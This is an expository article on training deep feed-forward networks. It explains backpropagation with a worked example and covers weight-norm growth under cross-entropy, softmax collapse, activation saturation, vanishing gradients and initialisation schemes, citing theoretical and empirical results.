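# Weight growth, activation saturation and overfitting in deep feed-forward networks, and what dropout and batch normalisation do about them

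## How a deep network is trained, and three things that can go wrong

A feed-forward neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output and passes them on, with no loops. The network is deep if several layers lie between its input and its output. Such networks sort images, sounds or texts into categories. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) also describes a small feed-forward network inside every block of the transformer, the design behind current language models.

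Training changes the network's parameters in many small steps, so that its outputs on known examples move towards the right answers. During training, the parameters can grow very large. Units can also saturate, meaning that their output barely changes when their input does, and then learning slows or stops. The network can also overfit, meaning that it fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Two common methods for addressing these problems are dropout, which randomly removes units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

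### Layers, weights and the loss

Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, $z$. The unit then applies a fixed curve, the activation function $\sigma$, and the output is its activation, $a$. For unit $j$ in layer $l$,

$$z_j^{(l)} = \sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)}\, a_k^{(l-1)} + b_j^{(l)}, \qquad a_j^{(l)} = \sigma\big(z_j^{(l)}\big),$$

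where $w_{jk}^{(l)}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $k$ in the previous layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. If the activation function were a straight line, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map and depth would add nothing.

Three activation functions are common. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps it to between −1 and 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For training, the slopes of these functions matter as much as their values. The sigmoid's slope is $a(1-a)$. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that this slope peaks at 0.25, when the activation is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the activation approaches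 0 or 1. The slope of tanh is $1-a^2$, which is at most 1. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones.

In a classifier, the output layer has one unit per class, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_j$ of these units into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The cross-entropy loss for one example is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.105 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9, and rises to 2.303 when that probability is 0.1.

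Gradient descent lowers the average loss. It computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a few examples. In its strict form it uses a single random example per step; the common variant averages over a small group, the mini-batch $B$:

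$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{\partial C_i}{\partial w},$$

with $C_i$ the loss on example $i$. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The weights start as small random numbers. If they all started equal, the hidden units of a layer would receive identical error signals and could never come to differ.

### One forward and one backward pass

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of one unit each and sorts inputs into class A or class B. Both hidden units use the sigmoid, and every bias stays at zero to keep the arithmetic short. The weight from the input to the first hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight from the first hidden unit to the second is 2. The second hidden unit connects to the class A score with a weight of 1 and to the class B score with a weight of −1. The training example has an input of 2 and belongs to class A.

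The forward pass computes the loss from the input. The first hidden unit has a pre-activation of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and an activation of 0.7311. The second has a pre-activation of 2 × 0.7311 = 1.462 and an activation of 0.8119. The scores are therefore 0.8119 for A and −0.8119 for B, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.8353 and 0.1647. The loss is $-\log 0.8353 = 0.180$.

The backward pass, backpropagation, works from the output towards the input and computes for each unit a backpropagated error $\delta$, the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's pre-activation. With softmax and cross-entropy, the output errors are the predicted probabilities minus the targets, so −0.1647 for A (target 1) and +0.1647 for B (target 0). For the second hidden unit, we multiply each output error by the weight on its connection and add the results, which gives 1 × (−0.1647) + (−1) × 0.1647 = −0.3294.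 We then multiply this sum by the slope of the sigmoid at that unit, 0.8119 × 0.1881 = 0.1527, to get an error of −0.0503. One layer further back, the weight is 2 and the slope is 0.1966, which gives the first hidden unit an error of −0.0198.

The gradient for any weight is now the activation that enters through it times the error of the unit it leads to. For the very first weight, written out in full, that is

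$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{input}} \times \underbrace{0.1966}_{\text{slope}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}} \times \underbrace{0.1527}_{\text{slope}} \times \underbrace{(-0.3294)}_{\text{from the output}} = -0.0396.$$

The same rule holds in a network of any size:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{jk}^{(l)}} = a_k^{(l-1)}\,\delta_j^{(l)}, \qquad \delta_j^{(l)} = \sigma'\big(z_j^{(l)}\big)\sum_m w_{mj}^{(l+1)}\,\delta_m^{(l+1)}.$$

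Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, prove both equations with the chain rule. Each layer that the error passes through on its way back multiplies it by another weight and another slope. Over many layers, the product can shrink towards zero, which is the vanishing gradient problem, or grow very large. The computation needed for the backward pass grows with the network in the same way as for the forward pass, because each layer reuses the errors from the layer above.

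The choice of loss also affects the product. Higham and Higham use the squared error, which gives the output error an extra slope factor, so an output unit that is badly wrong but on a flat part of its sigmoid sends back almost no signal. Softmax with cross-entropy doesn't have this factor. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that this combination worked much better than the squared error for classification and produced fewer plateaus in the loss. Bandeira and colleagues note that cross-entropy has since become a standard choice for such tasks.

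With a learning rate of 1, a single step changes the example network as follows.

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | −0.0396 | 0.5396 |
| First to second hidden unit | 2 | −0.0368 | 2.0368 |
| Second hidden unit to class A | 1 | −0.1337 | 1.1337 |
| Second hidden unit to class B | −1 | +0.1337 | −1.1337 |

The probability of class A rises from 0.835 to 0.865, and the loss falls from 0.180 to 0.145. All four weights moved further from zero, even though the network already classified the input correctly before the step.

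### Weight growth, saturation and overfitting

Weight growth is an increase in the size of the weights during training. The usual measure is the weight norm, which is the Euclidean length of a vector of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). In the example, the norm of the four weights rose from 2.50 to 2.65 in one step. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reports a network with a much larger rise, trained to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical. Its weights began between −0.3 and 0.3, so the six weights into either hidden unit had a norm below 0.75. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the largest weights had reached 14.2, and the norm for each hidden unit, calculated from the printed weights, was about 23.

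It makes sense to compare norms for the same unit or layer at different times, because a vector with more entries has a larger norm even if its individual weights are no bigger. A large norm also does not prove that the network computes an extreme function. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases of a hidden layer and halving the weights of the next leaves every output unchanged.

A unit is saturated when its pre-activations lie where its activation function is almost flat. Suppose the weight between the two hidden units in the example were 10 instead of 2. The second hidden unit would then have a pre-activation of 7.31, an activation of 0.9993 and a slope of 0.0007. The gradient for the first weight would shrink from −0.0396 to −0.0006, about sixty times smaller, even though backpropagation would multiply the error by a weight five times as large.

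Saturation can be detected by plotting a histogram of each layer's activations. Sigmoid activations piled up near 0 or 1, or tanh activations near −1 or 1, indicate saturation, as does a large share of exact zeros for ReLU. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio plotted these distributions for networks with up to five hidden layers of a thousand units each, running the same 300 test examples through the network at intervals during training. A histogram that pools a whole layer does not show whether individual units are stuck at one extreme or switch between both from one example to the next. The slope is close to zero in both cases, but only the units that switch still carry information about the input.

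A network overfits when it fits features of the training set that do not hold for new data, and so performs worse on new data. Overfitting is usually measured by the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on a test set not used in training minus the error rate on the training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the gap slightly differently, as the absolute difference between the training error and the error over the whole population from which the examples come. Population error cannot be observed directly, so researchers estimate it using the test set. The training set is unsuitable for this because its examples were used to choose the weights.

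The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhao uses for a classifier fixed before the data arrive, the probability that the error measured on $N$ examples differs from the true error by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. For 10,000 test images, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is a worst-case bound and the typical difference is smaller, but a gap of a few tenths of a point between two single training runs may still be due to chance.

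The gap between training and test error can widen while the network improves, because a change to training can cut the training error a lot and the test error a little. A gap alone therefore does not show harm, and it has to be read alongside the test error.

### Failing to fit the training data

High test error can arise because a network has not learned its training examples or because it has overfitted them. A network with a training error of 30 per cent and a test error of 31 per cent has the first problem. It has hardly any generalisation gap, and a method against overfitting would probably make it perform worse. This is an optimisation failure if better weights exist and training did not find them. If the training error is 1 per cent and the test error is 15 per cent, the network has overfitted: training has reduced the error on the training examples, but much of what the network fitted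 does not apply to new ones.

The 1985 report by Rumelhart and colleagues describes an optimisation failure on a very small task, exclusive-or, in which the network must output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In two out of hundreds of runs, a network with two hidden units got stuck, with an output of 0.5 on two of the four input patterns after 6,587 presentations of each. Further training only made the weights larger. The four patterns were the entire task, so overfitting could not have caused this growth.

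Adding layers can also make a network train poorly in a way that is easily mistaken for overfitting. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks (feed-forward networks that reuse a small set of weights across an image) with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The deeper network had a higher test error, but its training error was also higher, so overfitting does not explain the result. He and colleagues argue that the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find weights that good.

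On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54 per cent, against 27.94 per cent for an 18-layer one. The deeper network again fitted its training data less well, although both networks already used batch normalisation. Adding shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, lowered the error to 25.03 per cent for 34 layers and 27.88 per cent for 18, so the deeper network now did better. Bandeira and colleagues describe these connections as a standard part of the transformer block today.

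### Weight decay, early stopping and two other methods

A regulariser is any change to training that aims to reduce test error rather than training error. Weight decay, one of the oldest, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, since the penalty contributes $2\lambda w$ to the gradient:

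$$w \leftarrow (1-2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}.$$

Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, break this equivalence. In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update in a network that learned family relationships. At that rate, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 350 updates, while a weight that keeps reducing the error settles where the decay and the gradient balance. They did this to make the weights easier to interpret. The network correctly classified the four relationships held back from training, but they report no run without decay for comparison.

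Early stopping ends training when the error on a validation set, kept separate from the training and test data, no longer improves. Bandeira and colleagues give 70 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing as a common split. Using the test set to decide when to stop would bias the test result, because the test examples would have been used to choose the network. Where weights start small and grow steadily, early stopping also limits their size, but only by ending training.

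Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step and uses all units at test time. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each pre-activation so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the mini-batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Bandeira and colleagues list dropout among the remedies for overfitting and batch normalisation among those for vanishing and exploding gradients.

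## Why training makes weights grow

In the worked example, one step of gradient descent moved all four weights further from zero, although the network already had the right answer. The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss, which for an example of class $c$ equals

$$-\log p_c=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{-(z_c-z_j)}\Big).$$

When the network classifies the example correctly, every difference $z_c-z_j$ is positive. Multiplying all the scores by the same number above 1 then widens every difference and lowers the loss without changing which class scores highest. In the worked example, doubling the two output weights would double the scores and cut the loss from 0.180 to 0.038.

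Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss, and the easiest way to do that is to make the weights larger. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimise it.

### One weight and one example

Take a classifier with a single weight $w$ and one training example, on which its loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weight moves against the slope of the loss, so

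$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+e^w$ and integrating from $w=0$ gives $w+e^w=t+1$. For large $t$, the term $e^w$ makes up nearly all of the left-hand side, so $w$ is close to $\log t$.

| Time $t$ | Weight $w$ | Training loss | Loss on a held-out example on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.107 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
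| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The weight never stops growing, but each unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before, because the gradient shrinks as the weight rises. The last column gives the loss $\log(1+e^w)$, which is roughly $w$, on a new example that the classifier gets wrong by the same margin as it gets the training example right.

### How fast the weights grow in larger models

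Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear classifiers with many weights behave in the same way. Their theorem covers a classifier that computes $w^\top x$ with no separate bias. It assumes that some weight vector puts every training example on its correct side, that the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially (as the logistic loss does), and that gradient descent uses the whole training set with a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate. The starting weights can be anything. Under these conditions,

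$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n w^\top x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for all } n,$$

where the label $y_n$ is 1 or −1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, which is the boundary that keeps the nearest training example as far away as possible. So the norm grows like $\log t$, while the direction settles down.

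The direction of the weights follows from the exponential in the loss. Suppose that two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary and the weight norm is 10. The nearer example then contributes roughly $e^{-10}/e^{-20} \approx 22{,}000$ times as much to the gradient. The nearest examples therefore end up determining almost every update. The direction converges slowly, with an error that shrinks only like $1/\log t$ for almost all data sets, while the training loss falls like $1/t$.

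The length of $\hat w$ is one divided by the margin $\gamma$, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The norm of the weights is therefore about $(\log t)/\gamma$, so halving the margin doubles the norm after the same training time. In the simulations of Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum did not change the final direction of the weights, but using Adam did.

For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues could only treat the case in which a single layer learns and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allowed all layers to learn. A network with output $\Phi(\theta;x)$ is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$:

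$$\Phi(c\theta;x)=c^L\,\Phi(\theta;x).$$

A ReLU network without biases has this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li assume a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail, some technical regularity, and that at some point in training the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Their result for gradient flow includes ReLU networks, but for gradient descent with finite steps they require a smooth network, which excludes ReLU.

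Their proof contains a short formula for the growth. Let $q_n=y_n\Phi(\theta;x_n)$, which is positive when example $n$ is correct. With the loss $e^{-q_n}$ per example, gradient flow gives

$$\frac12\frac{d\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{dt}=L\sum_n e^{-q_n}q_n.$$

A misclassified example contributes a negative term and pulls the norm down. Once the network classifies every example correctly, every term is positive and the norm can only rise. Lyu and Li show that the norm grows in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/L}$.

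The output grows like $\log t$ at any depth. Because the output also grows with the $L$-th power of the norm, the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, which is slower in deeper networks. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, this factor is 13.8 for one layer, 2.4 for three and 1.3 for ten.

Lyu and Li's result on direction is weaker than the linear one, because the limiting direction satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for a maximum margin, but other directions may have a larger margin. In 2019 they trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The margin divided by the norm to the power $L$ kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, with or without biases, although biases break homogeneity.

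*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks with shortcut connections and to activation functions that are only nearly homogeneous. The weight norm again grows like $(\log t)^{1/M}$, where $M$ is the order of the homogeneous function that the network approaches as its weights become large. The result requires the deviation from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the output, and the training loss to first fall below a threshold that depends on this deviation.

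### A different kind of growth in T5

These theorems describe the late phase of training, after the network has fitted all its training data. A language model hardly ever reaches this phase, because no model can predict every missing word in ordinary text, but its weights can still grow. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the weight norm in 104 saved checkpoints of T5-base, a transformer language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. Between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$, $\log t$ doubles while $\sqrt t$ increases about 32-fold.

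Merrill and colleagues explain the square root by the angle between each update and the current weights. If an update $\delta_t$ is at a right angle to the weight vector $\theta_t$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2=\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2+\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2.$$

If updates are perpendicular to the weights and constant in length, each step adds the same amount to the squared norm, so the norm grows like $\sqrt t$. In T5, the cosine of the angle between the updates and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero, so the updates were close to perpendicular. Their length was nearly constant, increasing slowly. If they had lined up with the weights, the norm could have grown as fast as $e^{\sqrt t}$ under T5's learning-rate schedule, but it did not.

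This kind of growth does not depend on correct answers. Any long series of sideways steps lengthens a vector, and for weights that feed into batch normalisation the gradient is exactly perpendicular to the weight vector. This explanation is simplified, because Merrill and colleagues analysed plain gradient descent, whereas T5 used a more complicated optimiser. In preliminary experiments, they found that the norm grew even with weight decay at its usual strength, and that only very strong decay prevented it.

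### Losses and penalties with a finite optimum

Under other training objectives, the weights can settle at finite values. With the squared loss $(w-1)^2$, the best value of a single weight is 1, and the loss rises equally on either side of it. Soudry and colleagues point out that for linear problems with more weights than examples, gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the data.

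Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the one-weight loss becomes

$$0.95\log(1+e^{-w})+0.05\log(1+e^{w}),$$

which has its minimum at $w=\log 19=2.94$. Contradictory data have the same effect. If 5 per cent of otherwise identical examples carry the opposite label, the classifier cannot get them all right and the weight again settles at 2.94. The unlimited growth thus requires both a loss that rewards certainty and a network able to fit every label.

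Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weight to the loss. Minimising $\log(1+e^{-w})+\lambda w^2$ gives $w=4.7$ for $\lambda=0.001$ and $w=6.6$ for $\lambda=0.0001$. Making the penalty ten times weaker makes the weight only 1.4 times as large, because the reduction in loss from further growth shrinks exponentially.

Adam changes this balance. It divides each gradient by a running average of its recent magnitude plus a small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. As long as the gradient is well above $\epsilon$, the steps stay about the same size however small the gradient becomes, so the growth does not slow down as it does in the one-weight case. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out where the growth stops. They measure it by the score margin $m$, defined so that the loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which means that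 $m$ plays the role of $w$ above. The gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$, and with weight decay the margin levels off when the gradient comes down to about $\epsilon$, at

$$m\approx\log(1/\epsilon).$$

For the usual $\epsilon$, the predicted margin is 18.4. Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 31 and measured a final margin of 17.9. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, the margins were 27.4 and 36.8, compared with predictions of 27.6 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the margins rose past these values and did not level off.

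### When the scores outgrow the computer's arithmetic

Barron and colleagues needed a corrected version of cross-entropy to reach these margins, because rounding makes the standard version fail at smaller ones. Computing the loss involves adding $e^{-m}$ to 1. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything below about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the term disappears once the margin $m$ exceeds 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the correct class's score. The limit is 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. For bf16, a 16-bit format, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.996.

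Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this failure softmax collapse and showed that it can stop a network from learning. They studied grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted its training data and then rises sharply. One of their tasks was addition modulo 113, with 40 per cent of all pairs of numbers as training data. Without a regulariser, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed at chance. With more training pairs, test accuracy rose until softmax collapse set in, and it rose for longer with 64-bit arithmetic.

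Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation by making two changes to the training. They first replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, and called the result StableMax. Without any regulariser, the network then learned to add pairs it had not seen, while its weight norm increased substantially.

The other change targeted weight growth directly. After a network had fitted its data, its updates pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layers, so they mostly scaled up the scores. Prieto and colleagues removed this component from each gradient, keeping only the part perpendicular to the weights. A small transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 iterations, without first overfitting.

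Softmax collapse can also undo what a network has learned. While the gradients are near zero, Adam's running average of their size decays. If the margin of a few examples then falls back below the limit, their gradients return at full strength, Adam divides them by a tiny number, and the weights jump. In one task without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw test accuracy drop from 61 to 23 per cent when the margin reached 16.6. With their corrected formula, which never adds $e^{-m}$ to 1 directly, accuracy kept rising to 85 per cent.

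Higher precision may only postpone the problem. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for a million steps without batch normalisation, and its scores grew too large even for 64-bit arithmetic. A four-layer network trained for as long on 1,000 MNIST digits remained stable in 64 bits. Few networks are trained for so long after fitting their data, and Barron and colleagues note that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

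### Rising test loss with falling test error

Growing weights can also raise the test loss while the classifier makes fewer mistakes. A held-out example on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss of about $w$, as the table for the one-weight case shows, so its loss rises for as long as the weights grow. Suppose a classifier gets 12 of 100 test examples wrong when $w=2.2$, and all 100 lie equally far from the boundary. Its average test loss is 0.37. If it later gets only 9 wrong but $w$ has risen to 6.9, the average loss is 0.62, which is two thirds higher despite a quarter fewer mistakes.

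Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss of a linear classifier grows at least as fast as $\log t$ if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example. In 2017 they reported the following values for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without a regulariser.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
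| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell by 3.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that improvement came before epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training examples. The later change of 0.2 points could be chance. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the loss can rise without reducing accuracy than that accuracy keeps improving after interpolation, the point at which the network fits every training example.

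Early stopping based on validation loss would select the first of these four epochs, which has the highest classification error. Soudry and colleagues recommend monitoring the classification error instead. That is sensible if only the chosen class matters, but if someone relies on the probabilities, the higher loss in later epochs is a real fault, because the network has become more confident in its wrong answers.

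More recent theory shows that the error can also rise. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers trained on partly random labels, with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. If gradient descent runs forever, the test loss grows without limit. In the paper's simulation with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, both the test loss and the test error rose as the classifier began to fit every label.

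### Cause of overfitting or by-product of fitting

In terms of classification error, large weights look more like a by-product of fitting than a cause of overfitting. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by ten changes none of its classifications. Its error can only change if the direction of the weight vector changes. However, some theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap grow with the norm of the weights relative to the margin.

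The results of Wu and colleagues on noisy labels fit this view. For a broad class of problems, they prove that any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error, while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. The exponential requirement holds whatever the classifier's norm, so the damage comes from fitting the noise. A classifier that fits mislabelled examples will often have a small margin, and since the norm is about $(\log t)/\gamma$, a smaller margin means larger weights. Large weights can therefore accompany overfitting without causing it.

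The networks with StableMax are further evidence that size alone does little harm. In Barron and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 31, these networks had score margins in the thousands and still reached 95 to 98 per cent test accuracy. Networks with the corrected cross-entropy reached 99 to 100 per cent with far smaller margins.

But the norm of the weights can influence their direction during training. While the weights are small, many examples contribute to each gradient. As the weights grow, the few examples nearest the boundary come to dominate it, and with noisy data these may well be the mislabelled ones. Keeping the weights small limits this effect and also helps to explain why early stopping resembles weight decay. Wu and colleagues show that for convex, smooth problems the two methods, when suitably matched, give weight vectors whose norms differ by a factor of at most about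 3.4 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained small networks on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen value. Raising that value by 15 per cent made the networks take 3.4 times as long to reach 90 per cent test accuracy. Truong then kept the higher norm but divided the scores by a constant to restore their original scale before computing the loss. This removed 83 per cent of the extra delay for addition modulo 59 and 89 per cent for addition modulo 97. The time the networks needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

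With cross-entropy loss, increasing the norm slowed these networks down mainly by making their scores larger. With squared loss, where the targets fix the size of the scores, the same increase lengthened training by a factor of only 1.7 to 1.9, and Truong leaves the cause of the remaining delay open. The experiments measure how long small networks take to generalise on arithmetic, and all the networks in the main comparison eventually did.

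## How activations saturate and stop gradients

When the weights entering a unit grow, its pre-activation usually grows with them and can reach a region where the activation function is nearly flat. For example, if a sigmoid unit without a bias has a pre-activation of 1.5 on some input, tripling its weights raises the pre-activation to 4.5 and cuts the sigmoid's slope from 0.149 to 0.011. The table also covers tanh and the softsign, $z/(1+|z|)$, which has the same range as tanh but approaches its limits more slowly.

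| Pre-activation | Sigmoid slope | Tanh slope | Softsign slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.181 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.0005 | 0.033 |

Larger weights also enlarge the error that backpropagation sends through them, which partly offsets the lower slope. For a sigmoid unit with one weight $w$ and incoming activation $a$, backpropagation multiplies the error by $w\,\sigma'(wa)$. As the weight grows, this factor rises until the pre-activation $wa$ reaches about 1.5, then falls. At a pre-activation of 4.5, it is about a fifth of its peak.

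Some units can avoid saturation even when weights are large, because large weights of opposite sign partly cancel in a unit with many inputs. *RepNN* (2026) gives the example of a tanh network with 300 units per layer and initial weights of variance 1. The pre-activations have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300}\approx17$, and at a pre-activation of that size the slope of tanh is about $4\times10^{-15}$. But about 9 per cent of the units in each layer have pre-activations between −2 and 2 by chance, and enough gradient passed through these units for the network to learn.

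Saturation also depends on the size of the input. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), which fits a tanh network to particle-scattering data, measures saturation as the average of $\tanh^2 z$ over a layer, which equals 1 minus the average slope of the tanh function. Saturation increased with the size of the initial parameters and was greatest where the inputs were largest.

### Vanishing gradients over five layers

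In a chain of five sigmoid layers with one unit each, the slopes alone multiply the error by at most $0.25^5\approx0.001$. Their product is 0.00007 if every pre-activation is 1.5, and $1.5\times10^{-10}$ if every pre-activation is 4.5. If tripling the weights causes this increase in the pre-activations, the larger weights also multiply the error by $3^5=243$, but the error reaching the bottom of the chain is still about 2,000 times smaller than before.

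At the sigmoid's steepest point, where its slope is 0.25, every layer would need a weight of 4 to keep the error constant. But with an incoming activation of 0.5, a weight of 4 gives a pre-activation of 2, where the slope is only 0.105, unless a bias cancels the shift.

### Variance formulas and initialisation

In a wide layer, the error travels back along many paths, so its size also depends on the number of units. Glorot and Bengio calculated how the variance of the signals changes from layer to layer before training starts. They assumed independent random weights with mean zero, zero biases, and an activation function such as tanh that is close to the line $a=z$ for small pre-activations.

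Let layer $l$ have $n_l$ units, and let $\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]$ be the variance of the weights leading into it. Each pre-activation is a sum of $n_{l-1}$ uncorrelated products, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[a^{(l)}]=n_{l-1}\,\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]\,\mathrm{Var}[a^{(l-1)}].$$

On the way back, each unit in layer $l-1$ collects errors from $n_l$ units, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta^{(l-1)}]=n_l\,\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]\,\mathrm{Var}[\delta^{(l)}].$$

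The standard initialisation at the time drew weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the previous layer. A uniform distribution between $-r$ and $r$ has variance $r^2/3$, so $n\,\mathrm{Var}[W]=1/3$. Five layers of equal width shrink the variance of the activations to $(1/3)^5\approx0.004$ of the original, and their typical size to about 6 per cent. In this calculation the signal fades because the weights are too small, without any unit saturating.

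To keep the activations the same size from layer to layer, $n_{l-1}\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]$ must equal 1. To keep the errors the same size, $n_l\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]$ must equal 1. Unless the two layers have the same width, no variance meets both conditions, and Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

$$\mathrm{Var}[W^{(l)}]=\frac{2}{n_{l-1}+n_l},\qquad W^{(l)}\sim U\!\left[-\frac{\sqrt6}{\sqrt{n_{l-1}+n_l}},\ \frac{\sqrt6}{\sqrt{n_{l-1}+n_l}}\right].$$

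For layers of 1,000 units, this normalised initialisation raises the limit on the size of each initial weight from 0.032 to 0.055. In their 2010 experiments with tanh networks, each layer multiplied a small change in its input by about 0.8 on average with the normalised initialisation and 0.5 with the standard one. At these rates, five layers would shrink the change to about 33% of its original size with the normalised initialisation and 3% with the standard one.

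The formulas also imply, to Glorot and Bengio's surprise, that under the standard initialisation the weight gradients start out about equally large in every layer, although all of them are small. Lower layers receive smaller errors but have larger incoming activations, and each weight's gradient is the product of the two, so the effects cancel. During training, the gradients became larger in the lower layers than in the higher ones, but the difference was smaller with the normalised initialisation.

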